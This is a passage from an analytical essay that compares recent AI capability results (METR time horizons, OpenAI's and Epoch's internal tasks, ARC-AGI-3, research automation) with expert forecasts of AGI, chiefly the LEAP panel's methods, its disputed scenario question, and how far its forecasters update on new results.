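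Because this curve is shallow, the same progress can look very fast or fairly slow. Doubling a task's length lowers success by about two percentage points, and newer models gain that much every 2.7 months. The length of task that AI can do at a given success rate therefore doubles in that time, which sounds faster than METR's trend. But the failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and this figure matters more to an employer waiting for AI to become reliable.

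If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect leading models to do acceptable work on 88–97% of these tasks by 2030, and better work than an average employee on 78–91%. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power and other inputs may slow. Even these rates wouldn't clearly meet LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat professionals at the 90th percentile. Because the study tests separate written tasks, it also can't show whether a model could do a whole job.

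OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports results from real work among the company's own researchers. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

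In OpenAI's earlier results from September, people also had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

These results are well below what one might expect from METR's horizons. If the typical tasks in OpenAI's two groups took three and six hours, a METR-style curve puts the October 50% horizon at a little over two hours and the 80% horizon at about 17 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google.

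Part of the difference comes from how people estimate the times. A generally skilled programmer takes perhaps ten times as long on METR's tasks as an expert in the task's field would, while OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own work. Naam finds that the gap is larger than this and still growing. But researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which could make progress look slower than it is.

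Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models she tested met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

### Open-ended research

Many researchers expect AI that is good at coding to become good at AI research too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described roughly this path. Academics were more sceptical than people at AI companies that this path would lead to explosive growth. AI is now very good at coding, but its results in research are mixed.

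METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

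In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on complete research projects, using research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but failed at deciding what would count as a good answer, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models might do better.

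A third test measures how much improvement a given budget buys. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. At that price, $10,000 of human work buys an improvement of about 4%. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each, and the best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. The contest's organiser thought about 70% of the AI systems' ideas were usable but many weren't very original.

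The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a similar division of labour at OpenAI, where staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher, however, said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at choosing ideas but wasn't at all sure this would last.

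AI can still speed up research a great deal while people choose the direction. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it was a year earlier, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. If intelligence does have a missing ingredient, researchers with such tools may find it sooner.

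### Learning on the job

Evidence of improvement is weakest for learning on the job, partly because this ability is hard to test. People learn a job over months, and none of the tests above lasts that long.

ARC-AGI-3 does show that a model can learn within one game. Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a version that let it run code, it built a small set of programs for each game. In one maze, it began with a program for finding its way, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols.

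Astra did much worse when it had to rely on its own notes than when the harness preserved its reasoning, so it may be much better at solving a problem than at deciding what to remember. An AI worker with months of experience would have far more to sort through than a player in one game. The present results don't show whether better notes and memory software would be enough, or whether the model would have to change its parameters as it learns, as LeCun and others would expect.

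### What produced the gains

The two sides also disagree about whether recent progress came from unstructured scaling. By late 2024 there were signs that this kind of scaling had become less effective. According to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Ilya Sutskever said that making models larger no longer brought proportional improvements. A month later OpenAI announced o3, which Chollet called a "genuine breakthrough". Its main advance was in reasoning, which depends on reinforcement learning.

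Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25. Training then makes the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The model improves without anyone showing it how to solve the problem. But if all eight attempts fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

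AI has improved much more at mathematics and coding than at choosing research questions, partly because the value of a research question may not be clear for years.

Reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation in sequence and correct mistakes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% time horizon without these steps is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its horizon on METR's tests is about a work week. The two sets of tasks are different, but written reasoning and tools seem to account for most of the gap between the horizons.

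Even without written reasoning, Astra did far better than expected. Earlier in 2026 the same researchers had predicted that models would reach a horizon of about 30 minutes this way by the end of the decade. Astra reached roughly that level in September, so the underlying model has become much stronger too.

Tools let a model get exact results where it would otherwise have to approximate. For example, it can write a program to search thousands of possible moves without losing track of any. The harness controls what the model can see at each step and how much of its earlier work it keeps, and these choices made a large difference to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

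People who expect scaling to continue think all this supports their view. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are general methods that improve with more computing power, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson. Nobody had to write down the rules of reasoning or design a world model for Astra. Progress has also been fairly steady, even as developers changed their methods. In August 2025, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not caused very large jumps that year. The METR horizon had doubled about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024.

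Those who think structure matters can cite the same methods as evidence. Developers added training in reasoning, access to exact symbolic programs and a form of memory, all of which critics had said plain language models lacked. Bengio and colleagues write that the 2025 gains came largely without larger training runs. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that networks with only seven million parameters and no pretraining on text achieved competitive results. The year's most important idea was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and tries to improve it.

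Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence that size isn't enough. They found that large models were better than smaller ones from the same period at short tasks, but only modestly better at long ones. Newer models were better than older ones of a similar size at tasks of every length. The comparison can't show why, because the newer models may have combined more computing power, better data and more reinforcement learning. METR also found that extra computing power didn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic, although this is only one company.

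The dispute is easier to judge as two separate claims. The first is that general intelligence needs certain abilities, such as building a model of the world or using abstract rules. Astra's results fit this well, since ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, much as LeCun and Marcus might have hoped. The second is that AI won't have these abilities until researchers understand them well enough to build them in. Astra counts against this, at least for games with fixed rules, because it developed its own notation and models through general training.

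More text and larger models were probably not enough to supply the missing abilities, but developers made rapid progress without a structural theory of intelligence. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) doubt that benchmark curves can show whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or only the result of larger budgets. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by holding computing power fixed and removing one component at a time, as ARC Prize in effect did when it ran the same model with two harnesses.

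### Results that would count against each side

The claim that a major ingredient is missing would be much weaker if AI succeeded at open-ended work using existing methods. For example, agents might produce research that independent experts accept about as often as they accept human work, or join an unfamiliar organisation and become steadily more useful over several months. Sceptics could reply that the missing ingredient had been added without anyone noticing, so they should say beforehand which additions would count as new structure and which as extensions of existing methods.

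The case for extrapolation would weaken if AI kept improving at checkable tasks but stayed below human level at research judgement after several more generations of models. OpenAI's figures allow an earlier test. Between March and October, agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from about 13% to 35%, which means the odds of success grew 3.6 times. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will succeed at 80% of such tasks by about September 2027. A success rate still close to 35% by then would suggest that METR's time horizons are a poor guide to real research, unless OpenAI's staff had started giving the agents much harder work.

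## Which explanation fits forecasters' stated reasons

A late forecast could come from technical uncertainty, the lack of a theory, caution or slow updating, and the date alone doesn't show which. The reasons forecasters give are more informative, because each explanation predicts a different pattern in them.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Technical uncertainty | Each forecaster spreads probability over several decades |
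| A missing theory | Forecasters with late dates say that AGI needs a breakthrough |
| Caution | They appeal to history, such as failed predictions and slow technologies |
| Slow updating | Their forecasts barely change after surprising results |

LEAP is the best source for testing these predictions because its panelists explain their answers in writing and many answer again in later surveys.

### How the panel works

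*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, which began in June 2025. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part.

The Forecasting Research Institute invited experts policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models and think-tank staff. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists completed a survey. Panelists could also recommend colleagues.

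People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI, made up 28% of the respondents but only 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI companies were under-represented, at 8% instead of 18%. The institute corrects for such differences by giving some answers more weight than others, which hardly changes the results.

Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, about three times as long as ESPAI takes, and writes an average of 92 words to explain each forecast. Experts earn $2,000 a year if they complete every survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. These incentives probably make the answers more careful than ESPAI's, although nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2050 for a long time.

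Murphy and colleagues also compared the four kinds of expert with one another. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This makes it less likely that LEAP's inclusion of economists and policy researchers explains why its AGI date is later than ESPAI's. But the groups are small, and the comparisons cover questions from 2025, not the later question about AGI.

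### What the 2050 date means

LEAP's AGI question, from spring 2026, requires most panelists to agree that a commercial AI system outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in one occupation is enough to delay AGI. The comparison is with performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals improve with AI's help. The cost limit is looser. For work a lawyer would do for $1,000, for example, the AI system could cost up to $5,000.

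In a footnote to its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone differently, as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That standard is higher than the 90th percentile, so a panelist who had it in mind would probably have given a later date.

The experts' median year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance they gave that panelists won't agree this century. The superforecasters' 2047 leaves out the same chance. To include it in the experts' forecast, we need the year Y for which:

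0.8 × F(Y) = 0.5

F(Y) is the chance of agreement by year Y, if it happens before 2100. The median is the year when F(Y) reaches 62.5%, halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 (50%) and 2065 (75%). A straight line between those points puts the median at about 2057. The true curve probably flattens over time, which would make the date perhaps a year earlier.

The adjusted date is better to compare with ESPAI, which doesn't assume that HLMI will ever arrive. Using it increases the gap between LEAP's experts and ESPAI's 2024 median of 2042 from eight years to about 15. The adjusted date also depends heavily on the chance of agreement before 2100. With the same conditional dates, a panelist who puts that chance at 95% has an overall median of about 2052, while one who puts it at two thirds has a median of 2065.

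Asking about agreement has a less obvious effect. Panelists might take several years to recognise AGI, which would make the date later. But they might also agree that AGI exists when it doesn't. The forum writer titotal shows how this possibility affects low probabilities, using an example about rapid AI progress. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel is 90% likely to recognise it if it happens, and 20% likely to report it by mistake if it doesn't. The chance that the panel reports rapid progress is then:

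0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

The same reasoning applies to AGI. A sceptic who thinks other experts are too easily impressed might give a higher probability to experts agreeing by 2035 that AGI exists than to AGI actually existing by then. LEAP's wording could therefore produce forecasts that are earlier or later than when panelists themselves expect the technology. The institute had also committed to running the surveys for a minimum of only three years, so there may be no panel to ask in 2050.

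### The disputed scenario question

People can easily confuse a forecast of how a panel will judge AI progress with a forecast of the progress itself, as a dispute in late 2025 showed. LEAP's panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. The panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

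Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and put her chance of winning at 90%.

In the same way, two people with very different beliefs can give the same answer to LEAP's question. Suppose one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. On average, that person expects 26% to choose it. The other might be certain that progress won't be rapid, but still expect 26% of panelists to choose "rapid".

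titotal adds that many panelists probably misread the question, since a superforecaster admitted having done so and even the report's authors described it in three different ways. By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The research team had a good reason to ask about the panel, because even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, the institute can count panelists' votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts this and suggests also asking panelists for their own probabilities.

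Bouchard originally objected that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Reading this may have led panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would have. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. It's hard to tell how large the effect was, because all the panelists saw the same three descriptions.

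The error matters less for the AGI date, because that question did ask for a probability and a year. The written reasons also still have some use, because the panelists explain in their own words what they expect AI to do.

### Are forecasters uncertain, or do they disagree?

Counting from 2026, the experts' 25% date is 13 years away and their 75% date is 39 years away. Someone who thought AGI needed a fixed amount of extra computing power, and knew how fast computing power would grow, would give a much narrower range.

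A wide range in a group's forecast can have two sources. Each person may be unsure, or confident people may disagree. Murphy and colleagues separate the two with a standard formula:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual averages

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. Suppose half the panel's forecasts centre on 2040 and half on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Each person's uncertainty then gives a variance of 100. The average of each forecast is 10 years from the overall average of 2050, so disagreement between forecasters adds another 100. The combined forecast has a variance of 200, half from each source, and a standard deviation of about 14 years.

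This is close to what Murphy and colleagues found. In the first three surveys, across all the questions that let people give a range, 49% of the variation came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The exact split depends on the curves the researchers fitted to each person's answers. The questions covered topics such as electricity use and drug discovery, so the split may differ for AGI.

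Experts can disagree widely about a single event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a tenth of the experts gave AI at least a 95% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while a quarter gave it about 30% or less.

Technical uncertainty explains part of the pattern, because individual experts admit to a lot of it. But if they were all unsure about the same obstacles in the same way, they would disagree much less. Many seem to have different ideas about how AI progress works. One panelist thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress by 2030, while another considered the progress in that period immense and concluded that highly autonomous systems were plausible.

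In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that panelists disagreed deeply in their explanations even when their forecasts were similar. For example, some attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenue without more staff.

### Do they say that AGI needs a breakthrough?

In the spring 2026 survey, the institute asked panelists which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. The institute's summary doesn't include their answers, but the reasons panelists wrote in 2025 address much of the same question.

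Those who expected rapid progress by 2030 mentioned continued scaling, the growing length of tasks AI can complete, heavy investment, and AI that helps improve AI. Those who expected slow progress mentioned energy, the cost of computing power, a shortage of suitable training data, poor reliability, and the difficulty of robotics. They also commonly argued that even the moderate scenario would require a "massive paradigm shift" in AI.

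This fits the missing-theory explanation, but these panelists also cited several practical obstacles. Murphy and colleagues describe reasons as "common" or held by "many" without counting how often each appeared, so we can't tell whether the need for a new paradigm was the main one. The reasons also concern AI in 2030, and someone who expects slow progress until then doesn't necessarily expect AGI in the 2050s.

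A question about AI's cognitive limitations gives a more detailed picture. In August and September 2025, experts predicted what share of LEAP's experts would consider each of these limitations serious at the end of 2030:

| Limitation | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
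| Generalization | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by noticing that one doesn't know something. Many panelists called metacognition and continual learning the core unsolved problem and saw no clear way to solve it. One wrote that "serious fundamental advances are needed".

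Panelists disagreed more about the other limitations. Some thought reasoning, memory and physical skills would improve with more computing power, larger models and more data. Others argued that the limitations are connected and that overcoming them will take entirely new architectures. The forecasts in the table are again about how panelists will vote, so they may not match the experts' own views.

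A weakness in AI can last even if no principle of intelligence is missing. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts about the barriers to automating most cognitive work, according to AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. Their report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), names insufficient reliability, insufficient adaptability and a low capacity for original insight. It adds that much of the progress on these limitations had come from using more computing power to train and run AI.

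Two other polls asked about scaling or breakthroughs more directly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a study of the future of AI research. More than three quarters thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60% predicted that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic.

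The AAAI result is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common. However, the association has a long tradition of research on symbolic AI, so its members may favour such methods more than other AI researchers do. It's also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to include. Reasoning models were new at the time, and some respondents may have counted them as part of scaling and others as a new method. The survey also predates most of AI's progress in mathematics and long tasks.

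The other poll is the small online one that Cybernews ran in October 2026. At least 18% of its 103 respondents thought both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that AGI already exists or will exist within five years. That is at least a third of the 52% who thought a breakthrough was needed, and the overlap could be much larger.

Even if Cybernews had chosen the 103 people at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so the poll can't show whether a majority of AI researchers think a breakthrough is necessary. An online poll might also attract people with unusually strong views. But the overlap shows that some researchers hold both beliefs.

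A forecaster can therefore believe that AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect AGI soon. A missing theory explains a date in the 2050s only if the forecaster also expects the breakthrough to take a long time.

A better test would be to ask the same people when they expect AGI, whether it requires a breakthrough, and how long that breakthrough will take. If the missing-theory explanation is right, people who say a breakthrough is necessary should give later dates than similar people who don't.

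### Do they appeal to history?

LEAP's panelists often mention history, as the caution explanation predicts. Several who expected slow progress pointed to self-driving cars, which took more than 15 years and over $100 billion to reach limited use. One said the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and computers about 25 years to have a similar effect. Others cited predictions by AI company leaders that hadn't come true.

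These comparisons usually support a particular argument about the technology, rather than a base rate calculated without considering how AI works. Panelists mentioned self-driving cars to show how hard it is to make a system reliable in every situation, and one roboticist made a similar argument about delays in sensors and communication. Many of the other examples concern how long people take to adopt a technology, which matters more for AI's effect on society than for when AGI becomes possible.

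Forecasters used a base rate most clearly when predicting progress on the Millennium Prize problems. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one solution in the next five years would be about 18%, close to the median expert's 20% for 2030.

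Some panelists also pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so they could give 2027 a low probability and still think AI was able to find a solution. Others thought the problems required a kind of creativity that current systems lacked, or architectures that didn't exist yet.

AI seems to have solved one of these mathematical problems. If it has, the historical rate was a poor guide because it came from a period when only people were working on them, and the arguments about creativity and architecture failed too. So either kind of reason can sound careful and still be wrong. This is only one case, though, and solving a mathematical problem is very different from doing every professional's job.

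### Do forecasts change after new results?

LEAP's AGI dates come from a single survey, so they can't show how much panelists have changed their forecasts. But in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the institute asked panelists to estimate how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale from 5 to 10. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as social media, level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture.

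Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the rest changed it by one level or less.

The movement was towards larger effects, but it was small for nine months of rapid progress, especially among the experts. This is only weak evidence of slow updating, because a person may be impressed by new AI systems and still expect companies and governments to take a long time to use them. The large downward revisions made by 11% also suggest that some people interpreted the news very differently, or that their answers vary a good deal between surveys.

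When the spring survey began on 20 April, the best AI system in METR's tests could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The panel's median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030.

Together these answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. For AI to take until 2030, the doubling time would have to rise to between two and a half and three years. The superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

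Doubt about the trend isn't enough to explain the experts' answer. Someone who thought the trend would probably continue, but might stall, would still have a median near 2027. The experts must either have expected a slowdown or not have worked out what their first answer implied. (The medians may also come from different people, but the gap is large.)

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, almost what the median expert expected by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon of about a work week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 10 hours on the simple curve used earlier. If that's roughly right, AI passed an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2026.

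These results fit the slow-updating explanation, at least for software tasks. They are weaker evidence about the experts' AGI date, because METR's tests hardly measure the abilities panelists were most worried about, such as continual learning and skill in the physical world. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so improvement in continual learning would be especially important evidence. If AI workers clearly got better with months of experience and the experts' median stayed near 2050, it would be much harder to defend that date by citing poor continual learning.
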